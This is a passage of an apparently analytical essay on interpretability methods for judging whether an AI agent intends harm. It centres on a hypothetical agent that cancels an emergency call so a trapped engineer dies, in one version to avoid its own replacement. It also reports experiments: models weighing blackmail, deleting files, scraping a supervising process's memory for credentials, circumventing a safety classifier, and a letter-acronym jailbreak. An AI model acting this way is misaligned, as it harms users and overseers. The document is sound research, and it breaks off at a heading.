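A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers need interventions like the California swap to find out whether the original model works the same way. But Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed during the intervention too, and they point out that this nearly forces a direct edge to behave as predicted, so the informative result is whether the effect reaches later features and the output. They also often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value to change the output, because setting it to zero did too little. That is closer to steering than to patching, so it is weaker evidence about what the feature did in the original run.

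Ameisen and colleagues found that, across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. They also made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged over further layers. A single step from a harm feature to a neighbouring feature is therefore more trustworthy than a route through many layers to the tool call.

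Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published cases are successes that prove certain mechanisms exist, but are a biased sample of what the model does.

### From particular harms to refusal

The published graphs most similar to the server-room case are about refusal. The researchers asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The request doesn't mention the danger, so the model has to supply that information. In the graph, features for the danger of mixing the chemicals feed features for harmful requests. These feed refusal features, which promote "I", the word that usually begins Haiku's refusals.

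*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also reports the effects of suppressing each group of features. Without the danger features, Haiku wrote the advertisement, although it eventually added a warning. Without the harmful-request features, it wrote a safety notice about toxic vapours instead of refusing or writing the advertisement. The danger information could evidently affect the output without passing through the harmful-request features.

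Lindsey and colleagues also used the transcoder's weights to look for connections that don't depend on one prompt. They found that features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail, fed a general harmful-request feature, which fed refusal features. The features for particular harms responded mostly to ordinary text, while the general feature responded when a user asked for something harmful. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning connects them to a general feature that triggers refusal.

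A jailbreak shows how a model can represent the parts of a dangerous situation without combining them. The prompt asked Haiku to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the thing they spelled. Haiku wrote "BOMB" and began to explain before it refused. Features for bombs and for how-to requests were active at the word "BOMB", but features for *making* a bomb became active only after Haiku had written "To make a bomb". When the researchers activated one of those features at "BOMB", with ten times its later strength, Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. Similarly, the server-room agent might represent the trapped engineer and the function of its tool without forming the action-harm link.

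### Outcomes that shape earlier steps

In these refusals, information about harm keeps the model from complying. If harm were the model's aim, a representation of the harmful outcome would instead help produce the step that leads to it. Haiku does something like this when it writes rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The "rabbit" features helped produce both the last word and the earlier word "like". When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku replaced "like" with a word that led towards "habit".

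They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and 70% of the lines ended in the chosen word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The planned word is also one that Haiku itself is about to write, so the poems don't show that it chooses actions for their effects on other people.

An arithmetic example is closer to choosing a means for an end. Haiku had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer and got 4. In the graph, features for 4 and 5 combined to produce 0.8, which Haiku gave as the cosine. Haiku therefore chose 0.8 because it would lead to 4. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's working consistently led to the new one. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, which Haiku can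 calculate, Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

Graphs can also separate an aim from a habit that has the same result. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that another team had trained to exploit supposed flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that recipes with chocolate received higher scores. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph contained a weak route to this answer from features for the reward model's flaws and stronger routes from ordinary recipe features. The researchers think training had also given the model a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate. But suppressing the features for the flaws changed the answer to "vegetables", so the aim of exploiting them made a difference too. Patching those features would have found their effect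 but not the habit. Path patching could have measured both routes, but only after someone guessed they existed.

### Tracing attention

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph mostly showed that Haiku had answered "B" because a feature for text following "(b)" was active. It didn't show how Haiku had identified 1945 as the right year. The server-room agent also chooses from a short list, so its graph might show only that it copied the name of the cancel tool from the prompt.

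Later work at Anthropic traces attention by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. A score depends on how well the query at the current position matches the key at a position the model might attend to. Researchers can therefore calculate which pairs of query and key features made the model attend to a position or ignore it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) apply this method to questions that involve harm. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in a set, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt began with a statement suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm. A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so Haiku usually represented which answer was correct.

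The cause was in the attention scores. A query feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative interacted with key features for harm, which reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. A standard attribution graph would not have shown this route from harm to the answer, because it treats the attention pattern as fixed.

The 48.1% accuracy is about what guessing would give, so it doesn't show that Haiku was trying to mislead the user. A model that always steered users towards the wrong option would have scored close to 0%. The harm features were also harder to control than the refusal feature. Suppressing a harm feature on the correct option didn't consistently restore accuracy, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests that harm information may be spread over more features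 and layers. Parts of the error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways that Anthropic hasn't explained.

### The graphs for versions A and B

If the server-room agent cancels the call in version A because the engineer's death would save it from replacement, the main route in its graph should be:

engineer trapped + cancelling stops the rescue → engineer will die → replacement prevented → cancel

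In version B, a separate route should favour cancelling, and the death should only hold it back:

power stays on → job finishes → cancel

engineer trapped + cancelling stops the rescue → engineer will die ⊣ cancel

The last symbol marks an inhibitory edge, which has a negative weight. Some invented weights show how the two graphs could produce the same behaviour. The output is the logit margin, so the weight of each edge into it is the weight into the cancel token minus the weight into the token that lets the call through.

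| Edge | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Engineer will die" → "replacement prevented" | +3.0 | None |
| "Replacement prevented" → margin | +2.4 | None |
| "Job will finish" → margin | None | +2.4 |
| "Engineer will die" → margin | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The margin is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4 in both versions, so the agent cancels about 80% of the time in each. Suppose a researcher removes the feature for the death. In version A, "replacement prevented" loses its only input, the margin drops to 0, and the probability of cancelling falls to 50%. In version B, only the inhibition disappears, so the margin rises to 2.4 and the probability to about 92%. In version A, the agent aims at the death and is also deterred by it, and the graph shows these two effects on separate edges. If the agent's knowledge of the death had no effect on its choice, the death node would have no route to either tool call.

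In a real graph for version B, the engineer's death might instead show up as a positive edge towards letting the call through, just as the danger features promoted a refusal in the bleach example. The edge into the margin would still be negative.

Building either graph requires a transcoder trained on the agent's own model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The graph also grows with the length of the prompt, and an agent's prompt may include a whole mailbox.

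### Gaps and labels

Pruning can easily remove inhibition from an attribution graph. When Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence for pruning, they sometimes set negative weights to zero instead of taking absolute values. In version B, this would remove the only edge from the death to the margin, so harm that counted against the action would look like knowledge that had no effect on it. With absolute values, the edge counts towards influence, but pruning may still remove it if it is weak.

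Graphs can also omit features that were successfully inhibited, because they normally include only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are active by default until features for a familiar name inhibit them. These features were inactive or weak when the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, so the researchers studied them by comparing this prompt with one about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When they strengthened the familiar-name features in the Batkin prompt, the probability that Haiku would begin a refusal fell from 99.7% to 9%, and Haiku guessed sports such as chess. Suppose the server-room agent lets the call through in version B because its representation of the death inhibits its features for clearing alarms. Those features would be missing from the graph, and the researcher would have to find them by comparing it with the graph for the empty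 room.

Error terms leave another gap, because they feed into features but have no inputs of their own in the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, Haiku refused it, but they couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. If an error term supplied most of the input to "replacement prevented" in version A, the graph could not show whether the agent's plan relied on the engineer's death.

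A graph from one prompt may not carry over to another with the same meaning. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A feature for the engineer's death might be active when the alarm message includes the word "trapped" but not when it contains only sensor readings, so the researcher would need graphs for several wordings. Even on a single prompt, the graph depends on the type of transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a question about Copenhagen produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced that chain to features in the first layer.

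People also mislabel features. Arithmetic is unusually easy to check because researchers can run every possible sum, yet Ameisen and colleagues at first misread a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5. They expect dozens of refusal features to be harder to tell apart. In version A, a wrong label could change the verdict about intention. A feature labelled "engineer will die" might instead represent that she will be out of the way, in which case the graph would not show that the agent's plan depended on her death. To check, the researcher could run a prompt in which she is away on holiday and see whether the feature is still active.

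## What a measured effect says about intention

If patching shows that the server-room agent's representation of the engineer's death changes how likely the agent is to cancel the emergency call, the death could matter because it helps the agent's plan or because the agent counts it against cancelling. For example, an agent might cancel 80% of calls when the room is empty and 1% when someone is inside, with the whole difference caused by representing that the person would die. The indirect effect would be −0.79, which is very large, even though this agent almost never hurts anyone. A researcher who used the size of the effect as a score for harmful intent would give this agent one of the worst possible scores.

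The sign is more informative. If the agent chooses by comparing consequences, the advantage of cancelling over letting the call through is roughly:

advantage = B + w × [d(cancel) − d(let through)]

Here d(cancel) is the probability, as the agent represents it, that the engineer dies if it cancels, and d(let through) is the probability that she dies if it doesn't. The weight w is how much her death counts in favour of an action, and B is everything else. Removing the action-harm link makes the two probabilities equal, so the bracket becomes zero and only B is left. How the agent's behaviour changes as a result depends on the sign of w.

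| Role of the harm | Weight w | Probability of cancelling once the link is gone | Plan-failure test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm as aim | Positive | Falls | Intended |
| Harm as cost | Negative | Rises | Not intended |
| Inert knowledge of harm | Zero | Stays the same | Not intended |
| Aim and cost together | Either sign, or near zero | Depends on which is stronger | Intended |

When the probability is already near 0 or 1, the logit margin shows these changes better.

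### Version B in numbers

In version B, the engineer has no say over the agent, and cancelling the call keeps the power on so that a computing job can finish. Suppose patching gives these invented results:

| Prompt | Source of the harm representation | Probability of cancelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupied | Occupied run | 0.30 |
| Empty | Empty run | 0.80 |
| Occupied | Empty run | 0.70 |

The total effect of the engineer's presence is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. Patching the empty-room representation into the occupied run raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.70, so 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 of the effect passes through the harm representation. The other −0.10 bypasses the patched activations.

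The harm representation therefore mediates 80% of the effect. The same calculation for version A gave +0.30 out of +0.40, or 75%. The percentages are close, but the patch removed a reason to cancel in version A and a reason not to cancel in version B. Any report of a mediated share should also give the sign of the effect.

The agent in version B still cancels in 30% of runs while representing that the engineer will die. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, objects to describing such harm as "merely" foreseen. In his example, Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks a terrible hangover. She would avoid the hangover if she could, but that only describes what she would choose in other circumstances. She actually chose a package that included the risk. The patched result of 0.70 likewise describes what the agent does in other circumstances. Whenever the agent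 cancelled, it chose a package that included both finishing the job and the engineer's death.

Roughley thinks that aiming at a result really differs from accepting it, but he doubts that the difference matters as much morally as the doctrine of double effect claims. According to that doctrine, causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means would not be. He thinks that how likely the agent believed the harm to be explains much of the intuition behind the doctrine. An investigator who agreed with him would want to know how probable the agent represented the death as being, whatever the sign of the measured effect.

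### When the harm serves the plan and also deters

In version A, where the engineer is about to replace the agent, her death could count both for and against cancelling. The weight w is then the sum of a positive part and a negative part, which path patching can measure separately:

| Route that receives the empty-room value | Probability of cancelling | Contribution of the route |
| --- | --- | --- |
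| None | 0.40 | – |
| From her death to preventing the replacement | 0.10 | +0.30 |
| From her death to reluctance to cancel | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| Both | 0.35 | +0.05 |

Ordinary patching gives only the last row, and a researcher could dismiss an effect of +0.05 as noise. If the agent writes out its reasoning before acting, the researcher has to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs. Telling 0.40 from 0.35 at two standard errors takes about 750 runs of each kind, while telling 0.40 from 0.10 takes about 15. Measuring the routes separately therefore takes fewer runs and gives more information, provided that the researcher has found them.

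The numbers in this example were chosen so that the contributions add up exactly. If the contributions of the two routes added up on the logit margin instead, removing both routes would lower the probability to about 0.24, and the net effect would be +0.16. So the researcher should measure the effect of patching both routes together as well as separately.

Path patching cannot separate the two routes when a single component serves both, but a different pair of prompts may help. If the trapped person is a visitor who has no say over the agent, the death can deter the agent but is of no use to it. The researcher can measure how much removing the visitor's death changes the logit margin, do the same for the engineer's death, and subtract. The difference estimates the plan's contribution, as long as the agent is equally reluctant to let either person die.

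The agent's reluctance doesn't make the death unintended, because its plan would have failed if the engineer had survived. A man who poisons his aunt for her money intends her death even if he hates doing it. Reluctance may help predict what the agent will do next, because a strongly reluctant agent should switch to a harmless way of avoiding replacement if it finds one.

### Guaranteeing the harm inside the model

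An experimenter can remove the action-harm link by setting both probabilities of death to 0 or both to 1. Ward and colleagues use the second counterfactual, in which the harm happens whatever the agent does. They tried to create it by adding a sentence to a prompt, but they could not separate the intended effect from the side effects, so it is worth trying to create it inside the model.

The patch has to keep the belief that the person will die and change only the belief that the death depends on the agent. Suppressing the concept of harm would not do this, and amplifying it would not do so reliably.

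Three kinds of prompt would isolate that belief. In the *decisive* prompts, rescuers are five minutes away and she has air for twenty, so she dies only if the agent cancels. In the *doomed* prompts, the rescuers are an hour away and she dies either way. In the *safe* prompts, the door will unlock by itself in a minute and she lives either way. Writing m for the mean activation in each group, a candidate direction for the link is:

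v = m(decisive) − ½ [m(doomed) + m(safe)]

Suppose the model represents two probabilities along separate directions: the probability of death if the agent cancels the call, and the probability if it lets the call through. Their values are (1, 0) in the decisive prompts, (1, 1) in the doomed ones and (0, 0) in the safe ones, so the formula gives v = (1, 0) − (½, ½) = (½, −½). Moving along v therefore raises the represented probability of death if the agent cancels and lowers it if the agent lets the call through, while the average danger stays the same. Subtracting only the doomed prompts or only the safe ones would have mixed the link between cancelling and death with the average danger. The reasons she is doomed or safe should vary across prompts, or v will also reflect details such as travel times and door locks.

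The experimenter then runs a decisive prompt and replaces the component along v with its value from a doomed run, at every later layer and position where the model could recompute the link. As a rough check, the patched model should still answer yes when asked whether the engineer is in danger, but should now answer no when asked whether the call could save her. The patch should then lower the cancellation rate in version A and raise it in version B.

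A harder test reverses which action would kill her. Suppose letting the call through would set off a gas system that suffocates her, and cancelling it would keep her alive. An agent that aims at her death should now let the call through, while one that treats her death as a reason against an action should become more willing to cancel. A patch that works by damaging the model is unlikely to shift the choice to match the reversed facts.

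### Acting because a harm will occur

The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that an agent may not intend an effect even if it would not have acted without it. Liao's *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008) sets out and criticises her argument. Kamm's example is a host who wants to give a party to have fun but won't if he has to clean up alone. He foresees that his friends will feel indebted and help. He gives the party *because* they will feel indebted, and would not give it otherwise, but he doesn't give it *in order to* make them feel indebted. For Kamm, their indebtedness removes an objection to the party but is not part of his goal in giving it.

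The server-room case can have the same structure. Suppose cancelling the call would keep the computing job running, but if the engineer got out alive, she would be so angry at being left there that she would stop the job herself. The agent wouldn't cancel if it expected her to survive. Removing the action-harm link would make it cancel less often, as in version A. By Duff's test it intended her death, because the plan would have failed if she had lived. By Kamm's distinction it may not have intended her death, because its goal was to finish the job and her death only removed a problem that cancelling had created.

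Researchers could tell this agent from the one in version A by suppressing a different representation, that the engineer would retaliate. The agent with the computing job should then still cancel whether or not she dies, because the job was reason enough. The corresponding test in version A is to suppress the representation that she is about to replace the agent, which should leave the agent with no reason to cancel.

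Kamm prefers another way of identifying intentions, which she takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. On her reading, someone who intends a result looks for means to it, tries another way if the first fails, and drops other intentions that conflict with it. An agent that intended the engineer's death would lock any back door it learned she could escape through, and would not send a colleague to help her.

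Liao shows that people can intend a death without meeting the first two conditions. At a party, your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts, and you notice that he is deathly allergic to them. You pass the tray. You never looked for ways to kill him, and you would not try again if he declined the nuts, but you clearly meant to kill him. So if the server-room agent left the door open, that would be only weak evidence that it did not intend the death, though locking the door would be strong evidence that it did.

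Liao also doubts that the distinction matters much morally. In his example, you invite a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because you enjoy his company. You foresee that he will insist on paying, and you wouldn't go if you expected to pay yourself. You don't invite him in order to make him pay, but you still seem to be taking advantage of him. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defends a view closer to Kamm's. It counts an effect as intended if the agent has it as an end or believes that it lies on the causal path to that end, and it distinguishes intended effects from effects that motivate the action. On that definition, a drop in cancelling after a patch is evidence about motivation, and evidence of intention would have to come from the agent's beliefs about how its goal will come about.

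For an investigation, Liao's position is the better one. The agent with the computing job relied on the engineer dying and would have let the call through if she had been going to live, whether or not it *intended* her death in Kamm's sense. Still, Kamm's cases show that "the harm was part of the goal" is a stronger claim than a fall in probability can support by itself.

### Causes that are not reasons

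An example from the philosopher Donald Davidson creates a different problem. In Bernstein's retelling in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, a mountaineer intends to rid himself of the man below him on the rope by dropping him at some point. Forming this intention unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip, and the man falls. Without the intention he would have held on, and what happened is just what he had in mind. But he did not let go on purpose, because his intention caused the fall by making his hands shake.

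Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and they don't agree on what distinguishes it from an ordinary one. Bernstein quotes Gideon Yaffe, whose theory of criminal attempts requires an intention to play its "proper causal role". Yaffe says that specifying this role is "a very difficult question for which I do not have a complete answer".

Bernstein distinguishes the climber from cases in which the causal chain deviates after the agent has acted. In one, an assassin shoots and misses, and the noise wakes a second assassin, who kills the victim. Such cases raise questions about who is responsible for the death, but they don't affect tests on a language model's choice, which concern only what led to the tool call. The climber's problem arises before the act, so it could arise inside a model.

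Suppose the server-room agent strongly represents the engineer's death as useful, and this activity interferes with the components that normally make it let emergency calls through. The agent then uses the cancel tool by default. Removing the representation would restore normal behaviour and reduce cancelling, so the effect would have the sign the table predicts for harm as aim. But the representation would have triggered the cancelling without being the agent's reason for it.

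A trigger should be less sensitive than a reason to what the action does. The climber's trembling would loosen his grip even if letting go were the only way to save the man. In the model, a trigger might respond to the concept of death and still produce cancellations when the engineer will die whatever the agent does. A reason would no longer favour cancelling in that case, and it would favour the opposite tool if the link between the tools and her death were reversed. The researcher can also swap the names of the two tools, or add a third tool that would kill her more surely. A reason should then favour whichever tool brings about her death, while a trigger might keep favouring the word "cancel".

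Passing these tests would not prove that the causal chain isn't deviant. A complex enough set of triggers could respond correctly to every change a researcher thought of. But the more varied the changes the chain handles correctly, the less it resembles a tremor.

### Information that a model can report and reuse

Reasons usually have more than one use. Someone who avoids a bridge because it is unsafe can also say that it is unsafe, warn other people and plan a different route. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations in Anthropic's Claude models that support this range of uses. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many parts of the brain can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the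 models have experiences.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the residual stream at the final layer, from which the model computes its token scores:

J(L) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(L, t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts and every position t′ from t onwards. It gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at layer L that makes the model generally more disposed to produce that token, now or later. Reading an activation through J(L) produces a ranked list of words. Researchers can also exchange two words by swapping how strongly the activation points along their directions, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

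An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues bears most closely on the difference between a reason and a trigger. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each with four kinds of task, and swapped the direction for each passage's language with the direction for another language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four tasks, although the swap changed only the answers to the first two.

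As with a probe, finding the engineer's death in such a readout would not show that the tool call depended on it, and information can affect a choice without appearing in the readout. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue a text with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When they asked the model how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

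In some of their experiments, they showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. The readouts contained words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these representations reversed the model's choice in both cases. This is more like acting for a reason than a tremor is, because the model combined the representation of what to do with the record of its last choice.

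Gurnee and colleagues also tested the part of a concept's representation that the lens can read separately from the rest. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" They computed a direction for each intermediate concept as a difference of means and split it into these two parts. The readable part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of prompts, or 6% when they held the readable part at its original value.

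A harm direction in the server-room agent could be divided the same way. If changing only the readable part changed the tool call, the agent would be using information about the death that it could also use to answer questions or choose between other tools. If only the remainder mattered, even with the readable part held fixed, the effect would look more like a habit or a trigger. Neither result would show whether the agent aimed at the death or counted it against the action, because an agent that spares the engineer can also report its reason. Telling those apart still depends on the sign of the effect.

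### A blackmail scenario and the limits of the readout

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to a test in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Just before Sonnet 4.5 replied, the readout included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". They interpret this as the model considering coercion. Yet across 180 ordinary runs of six such prompts, the model never attempted blackmail. Such readouts might reflect an intention to use the leverage, recognition of a temptation to avoid, or an understanding of what the story is about.

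Words such as "fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the readouts. When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so recognising the test had evidently kept it from doing so in some cases. In the large majority of runs it still refused, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. The experiment identifies one restraint on the model's behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether the representation of murder influenced the model's decision in either direction.

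More basically, the lens is limited as a test of intention because it returns a list of words without the relations between them, including the link between action and harm. "Engineer", "die" and "cancel" could all appear whether the agent represents that cancelling will kill the engineer, that it will save her, or that she will die regardless. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised in training that it bypasses the workspace, as the line breaks did. A negative result would then show only that the agent did not deliberate about the harm, even though training might have given it the habit because the harm was useful.

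### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that they have anything to do with intention. Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, warns against describing language models with words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends". On this view, w is a number that summarises how a program's output depends on its input. A thermostat's output also depends on its input, the temperature, but we don't conclude from this that it wants the room to be warm.

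The thermostat comparison is weak for an agent that passes the harder tests. A thermostat has one response to one quantity. Such an agent would change tools when the link was reversed, use a better means when it got one, and stop pursuing the death when it was certain to happen anyway. It would be responding to what its actions would bring about, which is much of what Duff means by acting for a reason.

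The sceptic has a stronger argument, which is that the reason may not be the model's own. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a model that had only learned to predict text, before further training gave it the assistant's point of view. A model can therefore reason about a murder on behalf of a character in a story, and the plan to let the engineer die might belong to a role that the prompt suggested. This makes no difference to the engineer, because the call is cancelled either way, but it affects whether the intention belongs to the model in any lasting sense, and so whether the same model would do something similar under another prompt.

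Intentions also last. On Bratman's account, as Kamm reads it, they make people keep pursuing a result and reject plans that conflict with it. A logit margin at the first token of a tool call doesn't measure either tendency. At that token, an agent might favour cancelling because of the engineer's death, then help to rescue her two steps later. The sceptic is right that one patched choice can't establish an intention of that kind, but it can establish that information about her death favoured the action because of what the action would do to her. A company deciding whether to leave the agent in charge of its alarms would have reason to act on that alone.

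## Experiments on harmful actions by AI agents

The experiments closest to the server-room test come from Anthropic, which can change the activations of its own Claude models while they work as agents. The models in these experiments destroyed data, searched for passwords and blackmailed an executive. Some of the experiments come close to patching a representation of harm to a person and checking whether the agent still acts, but none of them does exactly that.

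### Destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model, includes a study of why early versions sometimes acted recklessly. Anthropic's staff had used these versions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The researchers collected transcripts in which the model did something irreversible or hard to reverse without adequate permission, or against an explicit instruction. These actions included deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete, overwriting another developer's work, and changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

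The researchers cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and had the model continue from that point many times. This measures how often the model takes the action when everything leading up to it is held fixed. An investigator could do the same with the server-room agent's transcript, cutting it off just before the tool call that cancelled the emergency call.

The researchers then steered the model with a large panel of directions. They had built emotion vectors from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion, and persona vectors from prompts that tell the model to act with a particular personality. They also tried features from a sparse autoencoder. Three groups of directions had reliable effects:

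| Direction added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| Careful personalities, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

When researchers test many directions, some will seem to have reliable effects by chance. But the same pattern also appeared in unsteered runs. The researchers compared the turns before a destructive action with the turns before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar transcripts. Before destructive actions, the positive-emotion vectors were more active, and the vectors for negative emotions and careful personalities were less active.

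Anthropic found the effect of the emotions "somewhat unexpected". It suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while the other two groups make it deliberate, which generally includes considering an action's risks. If so, the model treats risk as a reason not to act, because it acts less often when it considers the risk more. But the researchers steered emotions and personalities, not the representation of risk, and deliberation might also have helped the model find a better way to do the task. A researcher could separate these explanations by adding the "perfectionist" vector while holding the risk features at their unsteered values. If the vector no longer reduced destructive actions, its effect must have passed through those features.

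The experiment could also use a better control. When Anthropic steered the same model's awareness of being tested, it compared the results with those from vectors built from harmless pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Anthropic reported no such comparison for the destructive actions. The opposite effects of positive and negative emotions partly make up for this, since steering that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce both.

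All of this harm was to data and computer systems. A person loses work when an agent deletes their files, but no one's life was at risk. A representation of someone's death might affect a model's choices differently. Anthropic believes that the final version of Mythos Preview behaves this way much less often, and less severely, than the versions it studied.

### The search for credentials

In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model didn't have the credentials to sign it and reported this. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens and read the source code that handled credentials. Finally, it tried to extract tokens from the live memory of the process that was supervising it.

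A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected that process, and grew stronger during the memory scan. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" peaked when the model suggested tools that can copy a program's raw memory. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. The verbalizer can invent details, but its descriptions matched the features, and one described the plan as "risky". Anthropic concludes that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback were also active, and Anthropic speculates that the drive to complete the task outweighed the risk.

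That would be harm as cost, but the active features fit inert knowledge equally well, because the model might have searched for the tokens in the same way without them. The researchers therefore resampled this transcript while steering the "unsafe and risky code" feature. When they suppressed it, the model no longer considered inspecting the supervising process and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it moderately, the model also searched for credentials less often, but this time because it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad behaviour more common, and stronger amplification reduced it.

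These results appear to contradict each other, because the effect of suppression suggests that the model was aiming at harm, while the effect of amplification suggests that it treated harm as a reason not to act. Anthropic suggests that the feature carries both the idea of the risky action and a negative connotation, so a weak signal can evoke the idea while a strong one triggers refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, but this supports the explanation only weakly, because even the top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", have a cosine similarity of just 0.13 with the feature.

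An example with invented numbers shows how one feature could do both. Suppose the model's chance of searching for credentials is its chance of thinking of the search multiplied by its chance of going ahead once it has thought of it.

| "Unsafe and risky code" feature | Chance of thinking of the search | Chance of going ahead | Chance of searching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suppressed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
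| Left alone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Amplified | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

In this example, a stronger feature always makes the model less willing to go ahead with a search. Suppressing the feature still cuts searches from 60% to 9%, because the model then rarely thinks of searching. A researcher who measured only the effect of suppression would conclude that the model searched partly because the search was risky.

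A researcher could avoid this problem by mentioning the memory scan in the prompt, so that suppressing the feature couldn't remove the idea. If the model then searched more often, the feature had been discouraging the search. If the rate stayed the same, the model's knowledge of the risk had not affected how often it searched. The server-room prompt already names both tools, so the agent doesn't have to think of cancelling. The problem could return, however, if the patch also removed the information about what the cancel tool does.

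The refusals under amplification are evidence that a strong enough representation of risk makes this model less likely to act. They don't show what the feature did at its original strength, when the model went ahead. To find out, the researcher could patch in the feature's value from a matched run in which the user owns the process and has authorised the model to read its memory. The published result also comes from a single transcript, and another language model judged whether each new continuation kept searching.

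### Features that track rule-breaking

Another episode shows why a feature with an alarming label may not represent harm. During training, a task required Mythos Preview to delete some files, but because of a bug the model had no tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing so. The files were supposed to be deleted anyway, and Anthropic describes the solution as valid, so the model apparently hurt nobody, although it did get around an implied restriction.

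In the other episode, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate. It then planned to leave a place in the script where the setting could go, with a comment telling the user to add it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the comment, but the verbalizer described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic's interpretation is that the features tracked the fact that the model was circumventing a check, but not a judgement that this was wrong. (The classifier caught the workaround too, and the model then wrote a clean script.)

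Harm and rule-breaking usually occur together in an agent's actions, so researchers can easily mistake a feature that represents one for a feature that represents the other unless they also test it on cases that involve only one of them.

### Two attempts to hide wrongdoing

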